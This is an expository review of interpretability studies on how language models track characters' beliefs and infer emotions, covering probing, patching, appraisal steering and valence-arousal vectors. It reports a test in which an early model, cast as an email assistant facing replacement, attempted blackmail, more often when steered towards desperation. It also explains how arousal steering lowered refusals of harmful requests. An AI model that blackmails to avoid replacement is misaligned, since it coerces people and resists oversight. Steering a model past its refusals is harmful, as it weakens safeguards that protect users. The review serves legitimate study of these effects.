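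The common-source explanation is an obvious alternative here, since people often write about what others wrongly believe. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared 41 models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character would know. But language statistics did not fully explain the effect in people. We can't tell from a model's answers alone how it reached them, so researchers examined the activations.

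### Probing and steering a character's beliefs

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains and recorded the activations of every attention head in Mistral 7B. They then trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

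| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Linear probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Noor's belief is harder to decode because it depends on both the kind of milk and whether Noor saw the swap. Neither predicts the belief alone, so a head that supports a good linear probe must already have combined them.

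To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the most informative heads along several directions. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on questions about what the character believes.

| Direction added | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
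| "It isn't true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes it, but it isn't true" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The probe for the character's belief could decode that belief, but its direction had no more effect than a random one. The combined direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs. It also transferred to questions about what the character would do next, raising accuracy on false beliefs from 30% to 40%.

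This is evidence that the combined direction influences the answer, but it may do so crudely. In these stories, a character's false belief always describes the original state of affairs. Steering along this direction might therefore just favour the outdated answer, which would help with false beliefs and hurt with true ones. The results for a second model, DeepSeek 7B, fit this explanation. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, while the share of stories in which it got both versions right hardly changed (37% to 38%). In Mistral, that share rose by 27 points, which a general preference for the outdated answer would not explain.

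Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues later tested how robust such probes are. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they found that representations of a character's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while representations of the true state of affairs were stable. Both became more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Models' activations can therefore be brittle, as their answers are, at least in small models.

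### The lookback mechanism

Even a robust probe wouldn't show how a model computes what a character believes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this computation, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The task is to state what Bob believes the bottle contains.

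1. The model labels each item by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. The labels for characters and objects are in place by layers 20 to 34.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at the word "beer" holds copies of the labels "first character" and "first object", together with "first drink". The activation at "coffee" holds the corresponding labels for Carla, the cup and the second drink.
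3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model copies "first character" and "first object" to the last token. Attention finds the earlier token with the same pair of labels, which is "beer", and retrieves "first drink".
4. The last token holds the label "first drink" from layer 34 to layer 52. It doesn't yet hold the word "beer".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses that label to find the first drink and copies the word "beer", which becomes the answer.

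Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 5 lookbacks. In each, the model puts the same label in two places, and attention later matches the two copies to fetch whatever is stored beside the earlier one. This makes sense for a model that reads the story before the question, because it can label facts as it reads and then fetch only the one it needs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found something similar in stories about the contents of boxes. The models gathered the relevant information only after the question, rather than keeping an overall record of every box.

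The best evidence for step 4 comes from a patching experiment that can produce three different answers. In the original story, the correct answer to a question about Carla's cup is "coffee", the second drink. In a modified story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the modified story into the original. If the activation carried the word itself, the model should output "tea". If it carried only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which answers neither question correctly. Patching layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and patching layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. It is hard to think of another account of the model that predicts "beer", so the likelihood ratio is high.

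So far, Bob and Carla know only about their own drinks. If someone asks what Bob believes the cup contains, the correct answer is "unknown". Adding "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes it to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model uses a third lookback for this. It creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, and uses that label at the question to fetch information about the observed character, probably Carla's label. Patching only that sentence, from a story in which one character can see the other, worked up to layer 23, and patching only the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. We would expect this if the step depends on matching two copies of a label, because changing only one copy breaks the match.

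These experiments leave some doubt about whether the mechanism tracks beliefs. Nobody in the main stories has a false belief, since each container is filled only once and characters are at worst ignorant of what it holds. The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, so the model doesn't have to supply that principle. In the story without the extra sentence, the same steps would answer a question about who filled what, without reference to anyone's mind. Prakash and colleagues also ran a check on BigToM, the collection that Noor's story comes from, and this check does include false beliefs. They found similar steps in similar layers but call this evidence preliminary.

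### Separating belief from reality

A stronger test puts a belief and a conflicting fact in the same text, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used distributed alignment search on such texts in three families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the models store the colour and the point of view in different places.

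A small set of directions, called the value slot, holds the colour. Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, at 87–95% of full strength, so the slot doesn't distinguish the two. At the end of the question, another set of directions, the router, selects whose colour the model reports. The researchers tested this by taking the router's activation from a text about a different object with a different colour and patching it into a question about Anna's cup. The answer switched between blue and red every time and was never the other text's colour.

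A search for directions that change the answer may find some that the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed the router during ordinary processing. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to 0%, and removing random directions had almost no effect. This is much better evidence than Zhu and colleagues' steering results that a model uses the directions found.

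The study also contains an example of information that is present but doesn't control the answer. A linear probe on the colour word distinguished with perfect accuracy between colours from the sentence about Anna and colours from the one about reality. The interventions located the model's separation of belief from reality at the question, whereas someone relying on the probe would have placed it at the colour word.

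### Is this theory of mind?

The lookback account could support the psychological theory, replace it or describe the same ability at another level, depending on which claim of the theory we mean. At Marr's computational level, theory of mind means working out what people believe from what they saw or did, and keeping those beliefs separate from what is true. The lookback account describes how the model does this task, just as carrying the 1 is part of how people add, so it does not compete with the theory at this level. It also gives the claim some support, because changing who can see whom changes the answer through an identifiable step. We would not expect this if the model had only memorised typical endings for such stories.

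Psychologists disagree about the algorithm people use to reason about others' beliefs. Some think we apply general knowledge of how minds work, and others think we imagine ourselves in the other person's place. Neither view predicts labels for first and second characters, so finding such labels in a model doesn't support a claim that it reasons about beliefs as people do. Shared errors would be better evidence. Young children who fail the false-belief task usually name the object's true location, and Mistral also favoured the true state when it failed on stories like Noor's. But in ordinary text, most questions about what a pitcher contains concern its actual contents rather than someone's belief about them, so we should expect a weak model to make this error however it works.

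The most serious challenge to the match is that the mechanism may not be specific to minds. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele and colleagues used texts in which a flower is really red but has another colour in a painting, in the past, in a hypothetical situation or in somebody's belief. Directions trained to control one of these also controlled the others, at 71–89% of full strength, and belief did not stand out. By contrast, the brain's theory of mind network responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. If a language model uses the same directions for both, it can represent false beliefs without machinery specialised for them. That would also help explain why localizers did so badly at finding a theory of mind network in language models, and why Han and colleagues' patching effects were weakest for social reasoning. However, Steele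 and colleagues mostly tested colours and used models with about three billion parameters, which they found too small to infer reliably what a character had seen. A larger model might also have a mechanism specific to beliefs.

Ullman's transparent bag would be a good test of how far the lookback account extends. Prakash and colleagues specified in their stories who can see whom, and every container is opaque. A person who reads that a bag is transparent infers that anyone looking at it knows what is in it. If the model's visibility step depends on an explicit sentence about who can see what, the model should fail on Ullman's version. If a model succeeds, researchers could patch the word "transparent" and see whether the answer changes through the same lookback.

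## Appraisal theory and emotion inference

People infer what others feel as well as what they believe. We expect a barista who served the wrong milk to feel guilty if the mistake was their own, and angry if a coworker had secretly swapped the pitchers. Appraisal theory explains the difference by whom the barista blames. It holds that emotions follow from a person's evaluations of a situation, called appraisals, such as how pleasant it is, how predictable it was and who caused it.

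*From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) describes an earlier study in which people recalled times they had felt each of 15 emotions. Pleasantness separated the emotions best overall, but it hardly distinguished one unpleasant emotion from another. Responsibility distinguished the unpleasant emotions much better. People linked guilt and shame to their own actions (self-agency), anger to someone else's (other-agency), and sadness to circumstances that nobody controlled.

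Ellsworth and Smith (1988) reversed the procedure by asking 240 students to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted a particular appraisal, such as feeling responsible for the situation, and then to rate their emotions. Responsibility and control predicted levels of guilt, anger and sadness as expected. The theory had also linked uncertainty to fear, but neither certainty nor attention had the predicted effects.

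Roseman, Spindel and Jose note that several researchers relate appraisals to emotions without necessarily claiming that appraisals cause them. Smith and Lazarus tested whether they do by having people imagine scenarios designed to produce particular appraisals. The results supported the theory for anger, guilt and fear, but less so for sadness. *Guilt in Response to Blame from Others* describes exceptions in which people feel guilty because somebody else blames them, even when they hardly blame themselves.

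### Finding where a model infers an emotion

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) uses appraisal theory to argue that the emotion representations it identifies in language models are "psychologically plausible". The data came from *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022), for which people described an event that had made them feel one of 12 emotions, or no emotion, then rated their appraisals of it from 1 to 5. For example, the person who wrote "A housemate came at me with a knife" reported fear and rated the event 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency. Tak and colleagues count 6,800 events and 23 appraisals in the dataset, while *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) gives 6,600 and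 21.

The researchers gave each event to ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. They took the most probable of the 13 emotion words as the model's answer. Each model matched the writer's label roughly 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing. The rest of the analysis used only the events where the model and writer agreed, which left at least 2,700 for each model.

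They then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token, with one direction for each emotion, and took the highest-scoring emotion as the prediction. Accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then levelled off, around layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B.

To find out whether the models use this information, Tak and colleagues patched activations from an event with one emotion into the prompt for an event with another. Patching a layer's entire output did nothing in the early layers, but from about layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B it usually transferred the emotion. This should keep working in later layers, because each layer passes its contents on to the next. Patching only what the attention heads add is more informative, and this worked only in the middle layers (9 to 11 in the same model). All ten models had a similar pattern, though the paper charts the success rates without giving exact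 figures. Replacing the attention output with zeros or random numbers also did the most damage in the middle layers.

The results held across four prompt wordings and different numbers of worked examples. In another control, the model had to give the first word of the event instead of the emotion, and patching then worked best in the final layers, so the middle layers are not where the model forms every answer. But a model can copy a word without understanding the event. A harder control would have the model answer a different question about the event, such as whether it happened at work. If the middle layers mattered for that question too, they would be gathering the event's meaning in general rather than its emotion in particular.

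### Appraisal vectors and steering

Tak and colleagues trained a separate linear probe to predict each appraisal rating, which gave a direction v_a for each appraisal a. They compared it with the direction w_e for each emotion using cosine similarity, v_aᵀw_e / (‖v_a‖ ‖w_e‖), which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama 3.2 1B, the directions for pleasantness and other-agency aligned with the emotion directions broadly as appraisal theory predicts.

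The similarity was strongest in the early layers and fell to nearly zero by the last one. Tak and colleagues suggest that appraisals provide a foundation for emotions and that the two separate as processing continues. However, their linear probes read appraisals poorly from the early layers, where the match with the theory was closest, and much better from the later ones. Perhaps the early probes for both emotions and appraisals relied on a few obviously good or bad words, which would make their directions similar for a reason unrelated to the theory.

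The next step was steering. Appraisals overlap, so the researchers first removed from each direction whatever the other appraisal directions could account for:

z_a = (I − P₋ₐ)v_a

P₋ₐ projects a vector onto the space that the other appraisal directions span. They then scaled the remainder to length 1, multiplied it by a strength β and added it to the activation x:

x ← x + β z_a / ‖z_a‖

Suppose the direction for pleasantness is (1, 0) and the direction for other-agency is (−0.6, 0.8). Adding twice the other-agency direction also lowers the pleasantness score by 1.2, so if the model now answers "anger", we can't tell which appraisal caused the change. Removing the overlap with pleasantness leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1). Adding twice this new direction raises the other-agency score by 1.6 and leaves pleasantness unchanged.

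The table shows what happened at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the only model they steered.

| Change to the appraisals | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | More joy and pride |
| Less pleasant | More sadness, guilt and anger |
| More other-agency | More anger |
| Less other-agency | More guilt |
| More pleasant, less other-agency | More pride, no joy |
| Less pleasant, less other-agency | More guilt and fear, no anger |
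| More pleasant, less predictable | Surprise in place of pride |
| Less pleasant, less predictable | More fear than anger |

These results fit the theory well, especially the combinations. The paper's introduction gives the example of turning sadness into guilt by increasing self-agency, but its charts cover only pleasantness, other-agency and predictability.

Steering failed in most other layers. In the early layers it often had the wrong effect, and making an event more pleasant could reduce joy and pride. Tak and colleagues suggest that the middle layers overwrite earlier changes, but that would explain a lack of effect better than a reversed one. In the late layers, steering appraisals had very little effect, although adding an emotion's own direction still changed the answer. Appraisals are easy to read from those layers, so this is another case where a probe finds information the model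 no longer seems to use.

### Steering without appraisals

The controls don't address an alternative explanation for the successful steering at layer 9. Suppose a layer represents only which emotion the model is about to name, using one number per emotion and nothing about appraisals. Joy is (1, 0, 0, 0), pride is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Suppose also that people's average ratings are as follows.

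| | Joy | Pride | Guilt | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness rating | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Other-agency rating | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pleasantness direction | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Other-agency direction | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| More pleasant, less other-agency | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Less pleasant, less other-agency | −3 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

A regression can predict the ratings perfectly by learning the two directions in the table and adding a constant of 3. Steering towards "more pleasant" then favours joy and pride, because the pleasantness direction is a mixture of emotion directions. Steering towards more pleasantness and less other-agency favours pride, and steering towards less of both favours guilt. The steering results would therefore look much the same whether the model infers emotions from appraisals or the researchers rebuilt the appraisals from emotions, so the likelihood ratio between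 these explanations is close to 1.

In the real model's late layers, appraisals remain readable even though their directions no longer overlap with those of the emotions, so they can't be mere mixtures of emotions there. But steering fails in those layers and works at layer 9, where some overlap remains, as the rival explanation predicts.

Layer order could have helped show whether the model infers emotions from appraisals, since appraisals should then appear first, but the probes for both levelled off around layer 10. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions in the model, or that emotions may cause appraisals. One test would be to train the other-agency probe on events that all have the same emotion, so that its direction could not be a mixture of emotion labels, and then check whether steering along it still turned guilt into anger.

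### What the data can support

Keeping only the events where the model and the writer agreed on the emotion is reasonable for patching, because the researchers need to know which emotion they are trying to transfer. But it discards most of the data, and it discards more of some emotions than others. Llama 3.2 1B got 459 of 550 anger events right but only 6 of 275 shame events. It labelled 188 of the 550 sad events as anger, 162 as sadness and 74 as guilt. Responsibility should explain the differences between these emotions, but the model often confuses them.

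Those errors would have tested the theory better. If the model uses appraisals, it should represent the sad events it calls "anger" as somebody's fault, and correcting that appraisal should correct the answer. This is Harding's test for misrepresentation. With the errors filtered out, the results only support a claim about which layers matter when the model labels an event as its writer did. The different prompts don't extend that claim, because the researchers applied the same filter to each.

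Another problem is that the writers chose an event to fit an emotion before rating their own appraisals of it, so the ratings may partly reflect their ideas about what guilt or anger involves. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) found that emotion labels can influence how annotators interpret an event and assign appraisals to it. The activations do predict the writers' ratings, so the claim that they contain appraisal information still holds. But if the ratings already follow the theory, we should expect directions fitted to them to follow it too.

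The association is probably not just an artefact of this procedure. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes a project in which annotators rated the appraisals in other people's accounts, and these appraisals had the same links to emotions as in the original psychological studies. However, the project did not produce a model that predicted emotions better with appraisals than without them. Five readers also rated 1,200 of the events in the dataset, so Tak and colleagues could have separated the two sets of labels by taking the emotion from one reader and the appraisals from another.

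The task also requires the model to infer somebody else's emotion from a short description, whereas appraisal theory mainly explains how people's own emotions arise. The theory is still relevant because people may use the same appraisals to work out what others feel, but success at this task supports the claim that a model can infer emotions, not that it has them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character.

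The paper mostly limits its claims to emotion inference, but Tak (2025), in *ICT Research on Emotionally-Aware AI Accepted to ACL 2025 (Vienna)*, suggests that language models may rely on mechanisms similar to those proposed for human emotional reasoning. This claim has the least support. The common-source explanation fits the findings just as well, since people constantly write about whose fault something was and how they felt about it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* adds that successful steering doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model can use what it has learned about emotion words to predict text.

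### CAREBench

If models infer emotions from appraisals, changing the appraisals should change the emotions they predict. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested this with text in *CAREBench*. They collected 1,000 personal stories. The writers explained their appraisals in their own words, rated those appraisals on 22 scales and selected the emotions they had felt. For 500 of the stories, five other people did the same from the writer's point of view.

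The researchers looked for cases where a writer and an observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint. They gave a model the story with the writer's explanation, then replaced that explanation with the observer's and checked whether the model's predictions changed as the human ratings did. The table also gives each model's error in predicting the appraisal ratings and its F1 score for identifying the writer's negative emotions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an emotion or wrongly adds one.

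| | Negative emotions (higher is better) | Appraisal error (lower is better) | Appraisal predictions follow the new explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.639 | 0.357 | Moderately to strongly |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.630 | 0.365 | Moderately to strongly |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.617 | 0.430 | Moderately to strongly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.395 | More weakly |
| PsyLLM | 0.593 | 0.349 | More weakly |
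| EmoLLaMA 13B | 0.532 | 0.443 | Hardly at all |
| Human observers | 0.564 | 0.389 | Not tested |

Llama 3.1 8B, also one of the ten models in the Tak study, identified negative emotions better than the human observers and nearly as well as Qwen. Yet both its negative emotion labels and its appraisal ratings responded much less to the new explanations. PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, predicted the appraisals best of all but also responded weakly. Predicting emotions well therefore doesn't guarantee sensitivity to appraisals, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some models rely on associations instead.

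A model that responds strongly to an observer's explanation may not be responding to the appraisal, because the explanation may differ from the writer's in other ways. A weak response might only mean that a small or older model makes poor use of a long prompt. Most models adjusted their predictions of how intense the emotion was, especially when the explanation changed whether the event suited the person's goals, so they seem to be most sensitive to whether things went well or badly.

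When Sun and colleagues had the models write their own appraisal explanations and then use them, scores for negative emotions fell by 0.017 to 0.103, which is harder to reconcile with appraisals being a necessary step. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) also found that language models are poor at associating appraisals with specific emotions. The stronger models in CAREBench look more promising, but nobody has yet repeated the steering experiment on models like these.

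### The same coarse structure, with sharper categories

Even a model that gives sensible appraisals may organise emotions differently from people. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) compared 72 people in the United States with eight language models. The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. For each scenario, the reader imagines being in the situation and feeling a named emotion, then rates 17 appraisals from 1 to 11. Each person rated 30 scenarios, which gave nearly four usable human ratings per scenario for every appraisal.

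Six or fewer dimensions described most of the variation in both people's and models' ratings, and the emotions were arranged in broadly the same way. But in every model's ratings, different emotions were further apart than in people's ratings, and scenarios for the same emotion were closer together. A classifier used to identify the emotion from the ratings showed how large this difference was.

| | People | Language models |
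|---|---|---|
| Identifying one of 15 emotions (F1) | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Telling two emotions apart (accuracy) | 0.76 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Appraisals needed to separate a pair | 9.1 | 2.8–4.0 |

The models also agreed with one another about each emotion more than groups of people did. Some of this gap might arise because the human ratings combine many people who use the scale differently, while each model is in effect a single rater. The researchers report that the differences remain after they control for sampling noise. Naming the emotion in the models' prompts doesn't explain the differences either. Without the name, the models misidentified the emotion 47% of the time, but their ratings were still more sharply divided than those of people who had seen it named.

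The study compares ratings, not activations, and a model might represent many kinds of guilt internally yet still give stereotyped ratings. So the results don't contradict Tak and colleagues' findings about activations, but they do show that a coarse match establishes little. A model could place pleasant and unpleasant emotions correctly, and put guilt and anger on opposite sides of the responsibility dimension, yet still treat all guilt as nearly alike. Tak and colleagues did not design their study to detect this, and by keeping only the events where model and writer agreed, they probably removed many of the unusual cases that would have revealed it.

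## The valence-arousal circle in emotion vectors

The valence-arousal theory describes every emotion with two numbers, its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated or intense it is). It is much coarser than appraisal theory, which separates guilt from anger by who is to blame. Several groups have found these two dimensions in the activations of language models, and their results agree fairly closely with human data. But a model might show this pattern just because it knows what emotion words mean, so other experiments on the same vectors give more useful evidence.

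### Russell's circle

James Russell proposed that emotions lie roughly in a circle around the middle of a chart, with valence running from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. Psychologists call this arrangement the circumplex. Excitement is at the top right, contentment at the bottom right, gloom at the bottom left and fear at the top left. Neighbouring emotions shade into each other, and opposites such as excitement and gloom are on opposite sides of the circle.

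The evidence for the circle came from people's judgements. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) traces the idea to Charles Osgood's studies in the 1950s, in which people rated words on scales between opposite adjectives. Osgood found that good versus bad and active versus passive were among the main dimensions of meaning. In 1977, Russell and Albert Mehrabian published similar ratings of 151 emotion terms by 300 people. For his 1980 paper on the circle, Russell scaled 28 emotion words using several methods, such as having people group the words by similarity and analysing people's reports of their current feelings.

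Some psychologists doubt that two dimensions are enough. Fear and anger, for instance, are both unpleasant and intense, so they sit close together on the circle even though they lead to very different behaviour.

Much of the evidence for the valence-arousal circle consists of judgements about words. Anyone who knows what "gloomy" and "excited" mean can rate them without feeling either emotion. We should therefore expect any system that has learned the meanings of emotion words, including a language model, to contain most of the information that the circle summarises.

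### How the Claude study built its vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of the 171 emotions. It wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for 205,200 in total. The researchers banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms in the prompt, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations.

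The researchers then ran the stories through the same model and, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards. They averaged these results over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common. Finally, they recorded activations on neutral dialogues, found the main directions along which those activations varied, and removed these directions from the emotion vectors.

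Suppose a model has only three numbers per token, there are four emotions, and neutral dialogues vary only in the third number.

| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the overall average (5, 4, 8) | After the clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (7, 5, 9) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Fear | (3, 5, 7) | (−2, 1, −1) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| Calm | (7, 3, 7) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Sadness | (3, 3, 9) | (−2, −1, 1) | (−2, −1, 0) |

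Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. In the example, the first component is the first number, which accounts for 80% of the variation and separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. The second component is the second number, which separates intense emotions from quiet ones.

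In Claude, the first component accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. Across the 45 emotions that also appear in Russell and Mehrabian's human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

Sofroniew and colleagues treat this match only as a sanity check on the vectors. A more demanding check used pairs of prompts that differed only in a number. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user who felt great reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg, but only in later layers. The vectors therefore respond to a text's meaning as well as its individual words, though a model could understand emotions in this way without having any.

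### Steering Claude's choices

Sofroniew and colleagues base their main claim on steering. They had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, putting data into spreadsheets 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). The "hostile" vector had the opposite relationship (−0.74).

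They then added a vector to the tokens describing half of the activities and repeated the choices. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%. Across the 35 vectors they tested, the steering effects closely followed the original correlations (0.85). Comparing vectors is a useful control, because merely disrupting the model would not raise scores for one emotion and lower them for another.

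The researchers added the vectors to the words that described the activity. If the "blissful" vector makes Claude read the spreadsheet task as blissful, Claude should choose it more often, as it might if the prompt had called the task blissful. The experiment shows that the vectors influence preferences, but not that Claude was in anything like a blissful state when it chose.

The researchers also tested an early version of the model in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model attempted blackmail 22% of the time. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

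These results are much more striking than the circle, and the circle doesn't predict them. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, although the two emotions are at opposite ends of the valence axis. Arousal doesn't predict the results either. Steering away from "nervous", another intense emotion, increased blackmail, and in the transcripts the assistant was more confident and had fewer moral reservations. The effects seem to depend on what people do when they feel a particular emotion, most of which valence and arousal don't capture.

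### How much comes from the words alone?

Hollowell tested the common-source explanation by repeating the Claude analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B, using the base version, which was trained only to predict text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories to the same design, and the main analysis used layer 31 of Gemma's 46 layers.

Hollowell also ran a version that used none of the model's layers. A language model first looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Hollowell averaged the embeddings of the tokens in each story and then applied the same subtraction and clean-up. This average does not reflect word order or context.

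| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2, layer 31 | Gemma 2, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Variation in first component | 26% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variation in second component | 15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |

The embeddings alone reproduce a good part of the valence axis. The stories avoid naming the emotion, so this must come from the other words, which differ because frightened and contented characters do different things. The embeddings also reproduce most of the finer structure. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.96 before any layer has run, compared with 0.99 at layer 31.

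Arousal is mostly missing from the embeddings, though the contrast with valence is smaller without the clean-up, when the correlations are 0.38 for valence and 0.28 for arousal. Hollowell concludes that the network has to construct arousal itself. This makes sense because arousal often depends on context. "She sat by the phone" could describe a quiet evening or a desperate wait, depending on the sentence before it.

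Averaged embeddings capture the statistics of text very weakly, so the absence of arousal there shows only that arousal requires something more powerful. It does not count against the common-source explanation. Base Gemma is more powerful and also learned only from text, so the result at layer 31 shows that predicting text is enough to produce both axes. This seems to me better support for the common-source explanation than the embedding baseline, because it covers the whole pattern.

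Arousal also matches less reliably than valence. Hollowell does not count it as replicated, because it aligned stably with the second component only from layer 27 onwards and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, its median correlation with that component fell to 0.43. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and computer-generated scenes. Six emotions allow only a rough comparison, but valence matched human ratings fairly consistently across these sources, while the match for arousal varied much more.

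### A fitted circle

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* had more difficulty finding arousal. It used 27 emotion vectors from 211,225 labelled text samples, and in Llama 3.1 8B no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. The researchers therefore used regression to combine several components into each axis, fitting the axes to the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words. The correlations rose to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

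If the fit had been perfect, each emotion's position on the chart would have been its rating, and the chart would show only that the model's ratings form a circle, which we could have learned by asking for them. The correlations of 0.97 and 0.87 are close to a perfect fit. As the researchers point out, the method doesn't strictly guarantee a circle, because the ratings concern single words while the vectors come from whole passages. But the regression used ratings of the same 27 emotions that it then placed on the chart. Replacing the model's ratings with human ones gave similar or better fits, which mainly confirms that the model rates emotion words much as people do.

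The evidence for a circle, as opposed to two dimensions, is weaker still. The study measures circularity by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring would score infinity, and the three models scored 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76. For comparison, consider points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius R. Their average distance from the centre is 2R/3 and the standard deviation is R/√18, so they score

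(2/3) × √18 ≈ 2.83

By this measure, the emotions in the lowest-scoring model, Qwen3 14B, form a ring no better than a filled disc does.

As a fairer test, the researchers applied the fitted axes to 44,728 English words that people had rated but the regression had never used. The correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis explained about 5% of the variation in those ratings. The valence axis clearly generalizes to new words, while the arousal axis's apparent match with human ratings is much more a result of the fitting.

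### Why would emotion steering change refusals?

Steering along the fitted axes still had large effects on behaviour. Without steering, Llama refused 86.5% of a set of harmful requests. Steering towards higher arousal reduced this to 59.5%, and steering towards lower arousal raised it to 93.5%. Stronger steering had even larger effects but produced a lot of broken text.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* proposes that steering along the arousal axis affects refusal by changing which words the model is likely to use, which it calls lexical mediation. This is a simpler explanation than a calmer model being more cautious. Llama tends to begin refusals with particular words, such as "I can't", which appeared in 77.1% of refusals and in none of the answers that complied. "Here" appeared in 19.1% of the compliant answers. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with an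 output vector for each token, and a closer match makes the token more likely. The output vectors for refusal words lie slightly towards low valence and low arousal, compared with those for compliance words. Steering towards high arousal therefore makes "Here" more likely relative to "I can't", and once an answer has begun with "Here", the model will probably continue by helping.

A direction fitted to arousal can affect refusals without any emotion-like state. It will do so if the word "can't" occurs more often in subdued text than in excited text. As this explanation predicts, steering towards high arousal reduced the total probability of refusal words as the first token from 89.6% to 65.4%.

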